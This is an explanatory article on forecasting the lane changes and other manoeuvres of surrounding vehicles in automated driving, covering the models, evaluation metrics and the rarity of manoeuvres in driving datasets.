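# Predicting the manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles in automated driving, and why rare manoeuvres are hard to forecast

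## What does it mean to predict another vehicle's manoeuvre?

Manoeuvre prediction means estimating what nearby vehicles will do over the next few seconds. A manoeuvre is a named driving action with a start and an end, such as a lane change, a left turn or a stop. Engineers call the automated vehicle that makes the estimate the ego vehicle, and any other vehicle near enough to affect it a surrounding vehicle. Most surrounding vehicles have human drivers. People anticipate what other drivers will do from small signs, such as a car edging towards a line or closing on a slow lorry, but an automated vehicle needs an explicit model to do this.

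### From sensors to brakes

In an automated vehicle, forecasting comes between tracking and planning. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect nearby vehicles, and tracking software links the detections from one frame to the next to build a history of each vehicle's positions. The forecaster uses that history to predict each vehicle's movement, the planner chooses a speed and a path, and the controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Deo, Rangesh and Trivedi (2018), in *How would surround vehicles move?*, implemented detection, tracking and forecasting on a test car on Californian freeways. Eight cameras covered the car's whole surroundings, and a tracker followed every vehicle up to 40 m ahead or behind. The software projected the tracks onto a flat map centred on the test car. Each forecast used the last 3 seconds of a track to predict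 the next 5 seconds.

Missing sensor data can make a forecast less accurate. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) simulated blocked sensors by deleting 80% of the readings on neighbouring vehicles from drone recordings of German motorways. When they filled the gaps with the value that marks an empty space, unseen cars were indistinguishable from open road, and accuracy averaged over the three possible manoeuvres fell from 94.3% to 92.0%. Repeating the last known reading instead kept accuracy at 94.1%.

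*Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulation how a planner uses a forecast. A car comes up behind a slower vehicle and is about to swerve into the ego vehicle's lane. As soon as the forecaster predicts the lane change, the planner treats the car as if it were already in its destination lane. It then gives each lane a risk score, the sum of 1/TTC over the vehicles in it. TTC, or time to collision, is the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both held their speed, so a vehicle with a TTC of 2 seconds adds 0.5 and one with a TTC of 10 seconds adds 0.1. The planner selects the available lane with the lowest score. If that is the current lane, a car-following rule sets the braking. Otherwise, the controller steers along a smooth curve into the neighbouring lane.

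The forecast came about 2.5 seconds before the other car crossed the lane marking. A version of the ego vehicle without forecasts reacted only once the other car was in its lane, began to brake 0.97 seconds before impact, and hit it. Both versions with forecasts began to respond about 3.5 seconds before the time of that impact and avoided the collision. Peak deceleration was 6.4 m/s² without a forecast (measured before the impact), 4.4 with early braking and 0.6 with an early lane change. These figures come from one representative run of each strategy in a scenario where the forecast was correct. They show how much earlier a correct forecast lets the vehicle respond, but not the effects of a wrong one, such as braking hard for a car that never changes lanes.

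### A name or a path

Westny, Frisk and Olofsson (2021), in *Vehicle Behavior Prediction and Generalization Using Imbalanced Learning Techniques*, distinguish two kinds of prediction. Intention prediction assigns a probability to each behaviour on a fixed list, while motion prediction gives a trajectory, the sequence of positions a vehicle passes through over time. Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, point out that a trajectory shows where a vehicle may go without identifying the manoeuvre. The label "left lane change", on the other hand, does not specify when or how sharply the car will cross, and a planner needs positions to check for collisions.

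Many systems predict both a manoeuvre label and a path. Deo and colleagues use the label to choose which of several specialised motion models predicts the path. Asamoah and colleagues compute three paths for each vehicle, one for each label, and average them, weighted by the label probabilities. But if the model gives equal probability to staying in lane and moving left, the averaged path runs between the two lanes, where the driver almost certainly does not mean to go.

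Recognising a manoeuvre that is under way also differs from anticipating one that has not begun. *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026) deals with recognition. Its model takes a 10-second overhead clip and picks the description of what one vehicle does in it. Kılınç and colleagues define anticipation as inferring the driver's intention before the lane change physically starts. The boundary between the two tasks depends on when a lane change starts, which researchers define differently.

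### One lane change, second by second

Li, Li and Ni (2021), in *Exploration of lane-changing duration for heavy vehicles and passenger cars*, extracted 7,674 lane changes by passenger cars from highD, the drone recordings of German motorways that Kılınç and colleagues also used. The cars' mean speed was 29 m/s, about 105 km/h, and their lane changes lasted 5.7 seconds on average, with a range from just under 3 to almost 13. Heavy vehicles took about 6.2 seconds on average. At 29 m/s, a car covers roughly 165 m during an average lane change.

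In *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) define exactly when a lane change starts and ends. It starts when the car is at least 0.2 m from the centre of its lane and keeps drifting the same way for at least half a second. It ends when the whole car is inside the new lane and does not drift back during the next second. If the car crosses the lane marking halfway through the change, which is a simplification, the drift begins about 2.8 seconds before the crossing. (They call the car whose future they forecast the "ego vehicle", although it is simply one of the vehicles in the recording.)

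The observation window is the stretch of past motion that the model receives, and the prediction horizon is how far ahead it forecasts. The designer sets both. As the car nears the crossing, more of its drift falls inside the window. Asamoah and colleagues used a 3-second window and a 4-second horizon, and tested forecasts at four moments before the crossing. The last column below gives their F1 score for left lane changes on recordings of Interstate 80, a US freeway. F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and falls with both missed changes and false alarms. They selected scenes so that half contained a lane change by the central vehicle, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. The third column assumes the 2.8-second drift from the German example, so it is only a rough guide to what the model received.

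| Time left before crossing | Window covers (seconds before crossing) | Drift inside the window | F1, left changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 6 to 3 | none | 89.3 |
| 2 s | 5 to 2 | first 0.8 s | 91.8 |
| 1 s | 4 to 1 | first 1.8 s | 93.7 |
| 0 s | 3 to 0 | all 2.8 s | 95.6 |

Asamoah and colleagues treat a lane change as starting when the car's lane number switches, and they discard any sample in which the switch has already happened. Under Shi and colleagues' rule, the car has by then been changing lanes for seconds. If so, the scores at 1 and 0 seconds measure recognition of a lane change already under way, and only the 3-second score tests anticipation. When a paper reports predicting lane changes "before onset", it can therefore mean either recognition or anticipation.

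The horizon also changes the correct answer. Kılınç and colleagues ask whether a vehicle will change lanes within the next *h* seconds. If a car will cross the line to its left in 3 seconds, the right label is "keep" when *h* is 2 and "left" when *h* is 4. On a test set with equal numbers of lane-keeping and lane-changing cases, their best model was right 99.5% of the time at a 1-second horizon, 95.2% at 4 seconds and 89.2% at 6. Early forecasts are harder, according to Shi and colleagues, because a slight drift, a small turn of the nose or a gentle change of speed looks much like normal wandering within the lane. At 6 seconds the drift has usually not begun, so any evidence is mostly in the surrounding traffic. Consistent with this, Kılınç and colleagues found that data on neighbouring vehicles helped their best model most at the longer horizons.

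### How finely to name manoeuvres

Most highway studies use three manoeuvre labels. Researchers who want to give the planner more information use finer labels, which differ from study to study.

| Label set | Classes | Defined relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Three-class | keep lane, change left, change right | the vehicle's own lane |
| Deo and colleagues | lane pass (four kinds, by side and direction); overtake on the left or right; cut-in from the left or right; drift into the ego lane in front or behind | the ego vehicle and its lane |
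| Kulgod and colleagues | straight, turning, nudging around an obstacle, lane change, reversing, U-turn, getting on the road, cutting in from the parking lane, stationary, stopped, going off the road | the road |

The finer sets do more than subdivide the three basic classes. Deo and colleagues define an overtake as a car starting behind the ego vehicle in its lane, pulling out and accelerating past. They define a cut-in as a car passing the ego vehicle and entering its lane in front, though the term usually covers any vehicle that enters the lane close in front, whether or not it has just passed. The same leftward lane change can therefore be an overtake, a cut-in or, if it neither starts nor ends in the ego vehicle's lane, part of a lane pass. Kulgod and colleagues distinguish a parked vehicle from one waiting at a traffic light, which matters to a planner deciding whether to drive around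 it. Their set is coarser than the three-class scheme in one respect, because it has a single class for lane changes and does not separate left from right.

Adding manoeuvre labels splits the same hours of driving into smaller classes. In the freeway data of Deo and colleagues, the largest class, a kind of lane pass, had 110 tracks, and the left cut-in had eight. Such a large difference in the number of examples per manoeuvre is called class imbalance. A manoeuvre with only a handful of training examples is a few-shot manoeuvre, and the many kinds of event that are each rare in the data form the long tail. Kulgod and colleagues avoided the imbalance by choosing about the same number of clips for every label, so their counts don't show how often drivers reverse or make U-turns.

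Fine labels can still improve predictions. Deo and colleagues compared one motion model for all traffic with a separate model for each of their ten classes. Five seconds ahead, the separate models cut the average position error on overtakes and cut-ins from 2.68 m to 2.49 m, but by only 0.04 m over all tracks. The difficulty was choosing the right class, which the software did 83.5% of the time overall and 55.9% of the time for overtakes and cut-ins. Some of the difficulty may come from the labels themselves. When Zoox's expert labellers answered 360 of the multiple-choice questions about the clips, they matched the official label 88.7% of the time, even though they could see the whole manoeuvre.

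### Scoring a forecast

A confusion table counts forecasts by what the driver did and what the model predicted. The one below uses invented numbers for 1,000 moments of motorway traffic.

| Driver's action | Forecast: keep | Forecast: left | Forecast: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept lane | 920 | 12 | 8 | 940 |
| Changed left | 16 | 24 | 0 | 40 |
| Changed right | 12 | 0 | 8 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were correct, here 952 of 1,000, or 95.2%. Recall is the share of actual manoeuvres of a given type that the model forecast correctly. It was 60% for left changes (24 of 40) and 40% for right changes (8 of 20). Precision is the share of forecasts of a given manoeuvre that were correct. For left changes it was 67% (24 of 36). Low recall makes the ego vehicle react late, like the car without forecasts in the simulation, and low precision makes it brake for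 cars that stay in their lane.

The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It comes to 0.97 for keeping lane, 0.63 for left changes and 0.44 for right changes. Macro F1 is the average of the three, 0.68, so each class counts equally however rare it is. A model that always forecasts "keep" would have an accuracy of 94.0%, only slightly below that of the model in the table, but its macro F1 would be 0.32.

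A model can recognise almost all lane keeping and still miss many lane changes. Westny and colleagues ran the published code of an older model, built mainly to forecast trajectories, and found that it had a recall of 99.6% for lane keeping, 59.8% for left changes and 43.1% for right changes. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) reports accuracy of at least 99% at every horizon on the highD dataset, largely because lane keeping outnumbered each kind of lane change about 29 to 1. Macro F1, which weights each manoeuvre equally, fell from 0.94 at 1 second to 0.88 at 3 seconds for one of the two models tested.

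Even recall is hard to compare across papers, because authors count misses differently. For comparison with earlier work, Westny and colleagues counted a missed lane change only if the miss occurred in the last 1.5 seconds before the crossing. Under this rule, their basic model had a recall of 98.2%. Its accuracy over all three classes, with early forecasts included, was 81.9%.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% chance of a lane change end in one. Planners depend on this because the probability influences how cautiously the ego vehicle responds. The best model of Kılınç and colleagues had an average gap of 5.6 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the range from 20% to 40%, lane changes happened clearly more often than the model predicted, so a planner that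 ignored all forecasts below 40% would have missed more lane changes than the probabilities suggested. A correction fitted on separate data reduced the average gap to 2.2 points without lowering accuracy.

A model's calibration holds only for the mix of cases used to measure it. Suppose a model is well calibrated on data with equal numbers of lane changes and lane-keeping cases, and gives one car a 50% chance of changing lanes. The same evidence would justify a probability of about 6% in the invented table's traffic, where 60 moments in 1,000 precede a lane change.

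## How do models forecast what a nearby vehicle will do?

Most current forecasting models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. A training program feeds the network recorded traffic, compares the output with what each driver did next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Designs differ mainly in their inputs and in whether they output a manoeuvre, a path or both.

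### What goes in

Kılınç and colleagues compiled 28 inputs from the highD drone recordings, each sampled 25 times a second. Four are the forward and sideways speed and acceleration of the vehicle whose manoeuvre the model forecasts. The other 24 describe eight positions around that vehicle: ahead and behind in its own lane, and ahead, alongside and behind in the lane on each side. For each position, the model receives the gap, the difference in speed, and a flag showing whether a vehicle is there. Other models use the map, the vehicle's lights or raw video.

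| Input | Cue it supplies | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Position and sideways offset | drift towards a lane marking | drivers also wander within their lane |
| Speed and acceleration | braking, or speeding up to overtake | on-board sensors measure acceleration poorly |
| Neighbours' gaps and speeds | a reason to move (a slow car ahead) and room to do it | other vehicles block the view |
| Map | what the road allows or forces, such as an exit or a lane that ends | errors in the map or in the vehicle's position on it |
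| Indicator and brake lights | the driver's own signal | many drivers change lanes without signalling |
| Camera video | anything visible, including the lights | the network has to find the useful cues itself |

Deo and Trivedi (2018), in *Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles with Maneuver based LSTMs*, show how neighbouring vehicles change a forecast. In one example, the model assigns a small probability that a car in the right-hand lane will move left. The probability drops when another car draws level in the left lane, and rises again once that car has passed. In another example, the model forecasts that a car will brake before it has begun to slow, because the car in front of it has slowed.

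Extra inputs do not always help. The tree-based classifier of Kılınç and colleagues did best with 16 of the 28 inputs, and adding the vehicles alongside and the flags did not improve it. Their other model, which estimates how the inputs are distributed for each manoeuvre, did best with only the four inputs on the vehicle's own motion, because such estimates become unreliable with many inputs. Designers also have to decide which vehicles count as neighbours. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025), which uses recordings from German motorway junctions and from Hong Kong, ignores vehicles on a slip road unless they are within 6 m sideways of the car in question.

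Clean recordings make all these models look better than they would on the road. Drones recorded the highD dataset, for example, from above in daytime sunshine. Biparva, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2021), in *Video action recognition for lane-change classification and prediction of surrounding vehicles*, point out that a car's own sensors can measure another vehicle's position and relative speed reasonably well, but not its acceleration or heading. A model that relies on acceleration or heading will therefore have worse data on the road than it had in training.

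### Classifying a motion history

The simplest method predicts a lane change whenever a car's sideways speed exceeds a threshold. Kılınç and colleagues use this rule as a baseline. Its weakness is that sideways movement at a single instant could be a wobble or the start of a lane change, and telling them apart requires data from the preceding seconds.

A recurrent neural network processes those seconds frame by frame. It keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it with each frame's measurements. After the last frame, the state summarises the whole observation window. Plain recurrent networks tend to lose early information because every update overwrites part of the state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates, small learned functions with values between 0 and 1, which control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new frame to add.

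A final layer converts the state into one score per manoeuvre. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2 for keeping lane, 0 for moving left and −1 for moving right become 84%, 11% and 4%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the manoeuvre that took place. In this example it is 0.17 if the driver kept lane and 2.17 if the driver moved left, so confident wrong forecasts change the weights most.

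Transformers have largely replaced recurrent networks. A transformer compares all the frames at once, using an operation called attention. For each frame, it computes a similarity score with every other frame, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the frames' features. A slight drift 2.5 seconds ago can then affect the forecast directly, whereas in a recurrent network at 25 frames a second its effect has to persist through about 60 updates. Attention also works between vehicles, so a car approaching from behind can get a large weight and a distant one almost none.

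Asamoah and colleagues compared the designs on the same scenes from Interstate 80. An LSTM classified 74.5% of vehicles correctly, a pair of transformers 86.0%, and their own network, which applies attention to a changing graph of nearby vehicles, 90.1%. They also built up their network in steps and measured the F1 score at each step, averaged over the three manoeuvres and two freeways. The average was 61.8 with only the vehicle's own history and 67.7 with the other vehicles added. Linking the vehicles in a graph with explicit gaps, speeds and times to collision raised it to 80.2, and attention over neighbours and time raised it to 85.7. Each step also makes the network larger, so the gain may not come entirely from better information.

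Memory can also sit outside the classifier. Kılınç and colleagues classify each frame separately and then combine the results with a Bayesian filter, which updates a running belief:

new belief in *m* ∝ P(measurements | *m*) × Σ P(*m* | *m′*) × old belief in *m′*

Here *m* and *m′* are manoeuvres, the sum runs over all values of *m′*, and P(*m* | *m′*) is the chance that a driver's intention switches from *m′* to *m* between frames. Suppose the belief in a left change is 10%, and the latest frame shows a drift that is four times as likely if the driver is about to move left as if the driver is keeping lane. Ignoring switches, the belief rises to 31%, and two more such frames take it to 64% and 88%. If a stray frame is followed by one that favours lane keeping just as strongly, the belief returns to 10%, so the forecast does not flicker. The filter treats frames as independent given the driver's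 intention, which Kılınç and colleagues accept is only approximately true. Frames 0.04 seconds apart are nearly identical, so the filter can count one drift several times and produce overconfident forecasts.

### Forecasting the manoeuvre and the path together

A network that outputs a single path goes wrong whenever a driver has two options. Take a car with a 90% chance of keeping its lane and a 10% chance of moving 3.5 m into the next one. Suppose the network outputs a sideways displacement *y* and training penalises the squared error. The expected penalty is

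0.9 × *y*² + 0.1 × (3.5 − *y*)²

and it is smallest at *y* = 0.35 m, the average of the two outcomes. The penalty there is 1.10, against 1.23 for the forecast that the car stays in the centre of its lane. Training therefore favours 0.35 m, where the car will almost surely not be. The warning also disappears. A car 1.8 m wide that sits 0.35 m off the centre of a 3.5 m lane is still half a metre inside the marking, so the planner has no sign of a possible cut-in.

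Deo and Trivedi avoid the average by forecasting a separate path for each manoeuvre:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|*m*, X) × P(*m*|X), summed over the manoeuvres *m*

X is the positions of the vehicle and six neighbours over the past 3 seconds, and Y is the vehicle's positions over the next 5 seconds. P(*m*|X) is the probability of each manoeuvre, and P(Y|*m*, X) is the probability distribution of those future positions if the driver carries out manoeuvre *m*. In the example, the forecast has 90% of its probability around 0 m, 10% around 3.5 m and almost none at 0.35 m.

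The model has six manoeuvre classes, which combine three sideways options (keep lane, change left, change right) with two lengthwise ones (normal driving and braking). A vehicle counts as changing lanes from 4 seconds before it crosses the marking until 4 seconds after, to include preparing for the change and settling into the new lane. It counts as braking if its average speed over the next 5 seconds is less than 0.8 times its current speed. At 30 m/s, that means an average below 24 m/s, or a steady deceleration of more than 2.4 m/s², so gentler slowing counts as normal driving.

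The forecast takes three steps:

1. One LSTM, the encoder, compresses the seven position histories into a list of numbers.
2. A second LSTM estimates the probabilities of the sideways and lengthwise classes from the same histories. The model multiplies them, so a 20% chance of a left change and a 30% chance of braking give 6% for the two together. This assumes that the two choices are independent given the history, although a driver who pulls out to overtake seldom brakes hard.
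3. A third LSTM, the decoder, receives the encoder's summary and a code for one manoeuvre. For each future moment, it outputs the centre, spread and tilt of an oval region where the vehicle is likely to be. It runs once for each of the six manoeuvres.

On recordings of two Californian freeways from the public NGSIM dataset, Deo and Trivedi's model had a typical error (root mean square error, or RMSE) of 4.66 m at 5 seconds, compared with 6.68 m for assuming constant speed. An imitation-learning model had an error of 4.71 m, but its simulation moved the neighbouring cars along their true recorded paths. Deo and Trivedi scored only the path of the most probable manoeuvre, so that they could compare their model with models that output one path. As the arithmetic above shows, RMSE favours a compromise between two options over a commitment to one, so the comparison if anything understates the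 value of separate paths. When they supplied the true manoeuvre instead of the estimated one, the error fell considerably, so much of the remaining error came from choosing the wrong manoeuvre.

Later models use the same idea, but some of them combine the paths. Asamoah and colleagues, for example, average them, which brings back the 0.35 m. Their model's RMSE on Interstate 80 was 1.34 m at 4 seconds, compared with 2.14 m for the best rival, but RMSE does not measure how many of the forecasts lie between two lanes.

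In *MIAT* (Maneuver-Intention-Aware Transformer), Raskoti, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested how heavily to weight the manoeuvre in training. They replaced the LSTMs in an earlier model with transformer layers and trained it on 5.9 million entries from NGSIM. The training penalty is the path error plus λ times the manoeuvre error, where the designer sets λ. The table shows RMSE in metres.

| Model | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s |
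|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer, no manoeuvres | 0.61 | 2.17 | 4.57 |
| Earlier LSTM-based model | 0.42 | 1.69 | 3.67 |
| MIAT, λ = 1 | 0.40 | 1.65 | 3.61 |
| MIAT, λ = 10 | 0.42 | 1.71 | 3.69 |
| MIAT, λ = 200 | 0.44 | 1.58 | 3.26 |

Raskoti and colleagues highlight an 11.1% gain at 5 seconds over the earlier model. The gain over their own model with λ = 1 is 9.6%, which is a better measure of what the manoeuvre adds because only λ changes. At 1 second, when the car's current motion already determines most of its path, the error is 10% larger than with λ = 1. The error also does not fall steadily as λ grows. It was 3.42 m at λ = 50 and 3.51 m at λ = 80, so some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs.

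*KnowLCP* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) runs two transformers in parallel, one to predict the manoeuvre and one to predict the path. It adds three kinds of driving knowledge: measures of collision risk, the physical limits on a car's motion, and the strength of the driver's intention over time. It models the third with a neural ordinary differential equation. An ordinary network updates its internal description once per recorded frame, but a neural differential equation learns how fast that description changes, so its value can also be computed between frames. *KnowLCP* computes it at twice as many moments as the recording contains and passes the result to the path transformer. An intention that is growing quickly can then produce a sharper path than one growing slowly.

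The training and test data were 10,126 samples from NGSIM and 15,432 from highD, with 3 seconds of history and a 3-second prediction horizon. Recall for left lane changes was 98.2% on NGSIM and 97.6% on highD, against 90.4% and 88.2% for the strongest competing model. Removing the continuous-time intention lowered recall on NGSIM only to 96.7%, while removing the risk measures lowered it to 92.9%. The continuous-time intention mattered more for predicting the path. Without it, the RMSE for lane changes rose from 3.87 m to 4.13 m on NGSIM and from 1.02 m to 1.09 m on highD. For cars that kept their lane, a competing model without manoeuvre labels was slightly more accurate on both datasets.

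The recall figures probably depend partly on how the samples are timed. Each lane-change sample runs from 2 seconds before the start of the manoeuvre to 4 seconds after it. If the first 3 seconds are the history, the model's input includes the first second of the lane change, so the task is partly to recognise a manoeuvre that has already begun.

### Using video of the surrounding vehicle

Tracks leave out much of what a human driver notices, such as a flashing indicator. Biparva and colleagues instead treat forecasting as video recognition, using existing networks designed to recognise human actions. Their data come from PREVENTION, a set of motorway recordings made by a car with cameras, radar and lidar.

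For each surrounding vehicle, a program crops a square centred on the vehicle from every frame of the forward camera's video. The square is one to four times the vehicle's size. In most of the designs, one branch of the network processes these images, which show the lights, lane markings and neighbouring vehicles. A parallel branch processes optical flow, a map of how far each point in the picture has moved since the previous frame. Because the vehicle stays centred, its sideways drift appears as sideways movement of the road beneath it. A fourth design, SlowFast, processes the same video at a low frame rate to capture appearance and at a high frame rate to capture movement, without using optical flow.

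The best network received 2 seconds of video and forecast the manoeuvre 2 seconds before the middle of the rear bumper crossed the marking. Enlarging the square from one to four times the vehicle's size raised its accuracy from 86.8% to 91.9%, so the surroundings helped. Recall was lower, at 71.7% for left changes and 74.6% for right changes. The test contained only 113 lane changes, of which the network classed 11 as lane keeping and gave 19 the wrong direction. A wrong direction is arguably the worse mistake, since the planner may plan for a car to move away when it is about to cut in. The track-based model of Asamoah and colleagues seldom confused left with right, and most of its errors were lane changes classed as lane keeping.

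Accuracy was also higher 2 seconds ahead than 1 second ahead, even though more evidence is available closer to the manoeuvre. Biparva and colleagues attribute this to networks generalising better from a harder task, but the test included so few lane changes that chance is at least as likely an explanation. They left measuring how much the indicators contributed for later work.

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found that PREVENTION was still the only benchmark for predicting lane changes from video. It also criticises the task, because a lane change is nearly half complete when the rear of the car reaches the marking. This criticism applies most to forecasts made close to the crossing, because video that ends 2 seconds before the crossing includes only the start of the drift.

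### Several futures without names

Many current forecasting models for city driving predict paths without labelling them as manoeuvres. They take as input the recent tracks of all nearby road users and a map that represents lanes as short line segments. A transformer uses attention to relate every track to the other tracks and to the lanes, then outputs several alternative paths for each vehicle, called modes, each with a probability. For example, one mode might be a right turn and another a path straight on.

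Training has to keep the modes from all converging on the same average. A common method corrects only the mode that came closest to what the driver did. In the example with the 10% chance of a lane change, one mode can then settle near 0 m and another near 3.5 m, with probabilities near 90% and 10%. But nothing guarantees this division. At 30 m/s, a 10% difference in speed puts a car 15 m further along the road after 5 seconds, far more than the 3.5 m between lanes. Under a distance-based penalty, a model with six modes can therefore score better by using all six for driving straight on at different speeds than by using one for a lane change.

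*Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the data, since each recorded scene contains only one real future. Models often predict nearly identical paths, a failure called mode collapse, and give them probabilities that are hard to tell apart. Many developers therefore generate a large pool of candidate paths and delete those too close to a more probable one. *Mode-as-Sequence* proposes generating the possible futures one after another instead of all at once, with training that encourages the model to put the most representative ones first.

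A related design builds each path out of motion tokens, which are entries in a fixed list of small movements, such as "8 m forward and 0.2 m left in the next half second". The model gives every token a probability, a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the model then forecasts the next token from the extended path. Language models produce text word by word in the same way. To estimate the chance of a lane change, the program generates many paths and counts those that cross the marking. This sampling can miss rare manoeuvres even if the model's probabilities are perfect. Among 32 sampled paths, a manoeuvre with a true probability of 10% is missing about 3% of the time, and one with a probability of 1% is missing about 72% of the time.

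Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, measured how often a forecaster leaves out a possible future. They studied pairs of vehicles whose paths were about to cross or merge in nuScenes, a dataset of city driving. At each time step, they simulated one vehicle speeding up and the other slowing down, and the reverse, to find out which of them could still go first. They then checked whether the forecaster's futures included every feasible order. AgentFormer, a transformer from 2021 that outputs five joint futures for the whole scene, left out a feasible order in 69.8% of the time steps. Its most probable future had the right order 74.0% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a forecast that assumed constant speed. At least one of its five futures had the right order 89.3% of the time.

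The test had only 41 such pairs, and newer models may do better. The measure is also strict, because a feasible order may be one that hardly any driver would choose. The failures on two of the 41 pairs were more serious, because none of the five predicted futures had the right order even at the last moment when both orders were still possible.

### What explicit labels add

A model with labelled manoeuvres forecasts a path for every manoeuvre on its list. The model of Deo and Trivedi, for example, always outputs a path for a left lane change, even when it gives that change a probability of 1%, so a cautious planner can check the path for a collision. A model with unnamed modes provides this information only if at least one of its paths crosses the lane marking. A program can then estimate the chance of a lane change by adding up the probabilities of the paths that cross. If six modes have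 probabilities of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4%, and only the last two cross to the left, the estimated chance of a left change is 10%. If all six go straight on, the estimate is zero, whatever the true chance.

Labels also appear to help during training, although the evidence comes from freeways and from models with a few simple classes. They improved MIAT by 9.6% at 5 seconds and reduced path errors in KnowLCP, and Asamoah and colleagues found that tying each path to a manoeuvre raised the average F1 from 85.7 to 88.6. None of these experiments compares labels with a modern forecaster that outputs many unnamed modes, so it is unclear whether labels would still help such a model.

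A forecaster that first classifies the manoeuvre from a fixed list depends on both the list and the classifier. Lu and colleagues warn that a wrongly classified intention may spoil the path predicted from it. A manoeuvre missing from the list has no path, so Deo and Trivedi's six classes cannot represent a car reversing out of a driveway. A forecaster with unnamed modes or motion tokens could produce that path if its training recordings contain enough reversing cars.

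## How rare are lane changes and other manoeuvres in the data, and what does that do to test scores?

Drivers keep their lane for most of a motorway journey, so lane changes make up only a small part of any recording. Their share depends on the road, the prediction horizon and which moments the researcher counts. It also changes what a test score means, because the same model can score almost perfectly on one mix of cases and poorly on another.

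### Counting lane changes on motorways

Most studies split each recorded drive into single moments and label each moment with what the driver does before the prediction horizon ends. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* gives the ratio of no change to left change to right change in highD as about 250:1:1 for a 1-second horizon and 80:1:1 for a 3-second horizon. The traffic is the same, but with the longer horizon the last three seconds before a lane change are labelled "change" instead of only the last second. This triples the share of moments labelled as a change in each direction, from 0.4% to 1.2%.

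In *From Observation to Prediction*, Abouras and Elias (2026) counted the moments in highD and in exiD, a companion set of drone recordings from German motorway entries and exits.

| Recordings and horizon | Left change | Keep lane | Right change | Keep-lane moments per left-change moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD, 1 s | 150,645 | 36,080,998 | 178,715 | 240 |
| highD, 2 s | 271,444 | 33,058,674 | 320,126 | 122 |
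| highD, 4 s | 436,755 | 27,194,418 | 514,418 | 62 |
| exiD, 1 s | 316,972 | 13,857,584 | 200,593 | 44 |

The table omits four other rows. At least two contain copying errors, since their counts for lane keeping and right changes are identical. In highD, there are 2.9 times as many left-change moments at 4 seconds as at 1 second, rather than 4 times as many. This is probably partly because the drone films only about 420 m of road, so some cars cross the marking less than 4 seconds after coming into view.

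The exiD figures differ widely between papers. Abouras and Elias report 44 keep-lane moments for each left-change moment at 1 second, while *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* gives ratios from 8:1:1 down to 2:1:1. The 2:1:1 ratio probably describes a selection of moments rather than all the traffic on the road. At 29 m/s, a car covers 420 m in about 15 seconds, so even if every car changed lanes once, the 3 seconds before it crossed the line would make up only about a fifth of its time in view, whereas a 2:1:1 ratio puts half of all moments there.

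For *Teaching Vehicles to Anticipate* (2019), Wirthmüller, Schlechtriemen and colleagues used a fleet of test cars instead of drones to collect more than 30,000 km of highway driving, mostly around Stuttgart. They labelled the manoeuvres of the recording cars as a stand-in for those of surrounding vehicles, and used only inputs that an outside observer could measure. About 94% of the moments were lane following, and about 3% were lane changes to each side. That is much less lopsided than highD's 250:1:1, but the horizon was 5 seconds. Scaling highD's 0.4% to a horizon five times as long gives 2%, so the longer horizon accounts for most of the difference.

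The imbalance is smaller again when lane changes are counted per vehicle instead of per moment. Li and colleagues extracted one passenger-car lane change for every 14 of the roughly 110,500 vehicles in highD.

Any fixed horizon also creates a sharp cutoff. Wirthmüller and colleagues acknowledge that, under their 5-second rule, forecasting a lane change 5.1 seconds before it happens counts as a false alarm.

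### Turns, U-turns and cut-ins in cities

City recordings contain a wider range of manoeuvres, but many published counts describe the recording car, not its neighbours. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multiple Probabilistic Decisions from Latent World Model in Autonomous Driving*, sorted about 531,000 8-second episodes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset by the shape of the recording car's route. They counted an episode as a U-turn if the route bent with a radius below about 5.6 m. Gentler bends counted as turns, but the gentlest counted only if the car's heading changed by more than about 11 degrees.

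*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) uses a simpler rule to label 15,639 clips from nuScenes and from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. A clip counts as a turn if the recording vehicle has moved at least 2 m sideways by a fixed point in the clip. It counts as "stopping" if the vehicle has moved less than 2 m sideways and at most 2 m forwards, and as straight driving otherwise. A quick lane change can therefore count as a turn, and a car waiting at a red light counts as stopping.

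| Source | Recordings | Straight | Stationary or stopping | Left and right turns | U-turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Waymo Open Motion | 59% | 25% | about 15% | 1% |
| *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* | nuScenes and MM-AU | 55% | 32% | 12.6% | no class |

How scenes are selected can change these shares as much as the labelling rule can. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of unusual driving scenes, people filtered the candidate scenes by hand. In the resulting dataset, turns at intersections make up about 30% of the recording vehicle's behaviour, roughly double their share in the table. Training or testing a model on such a set involves far more turns than ordinary driving would.

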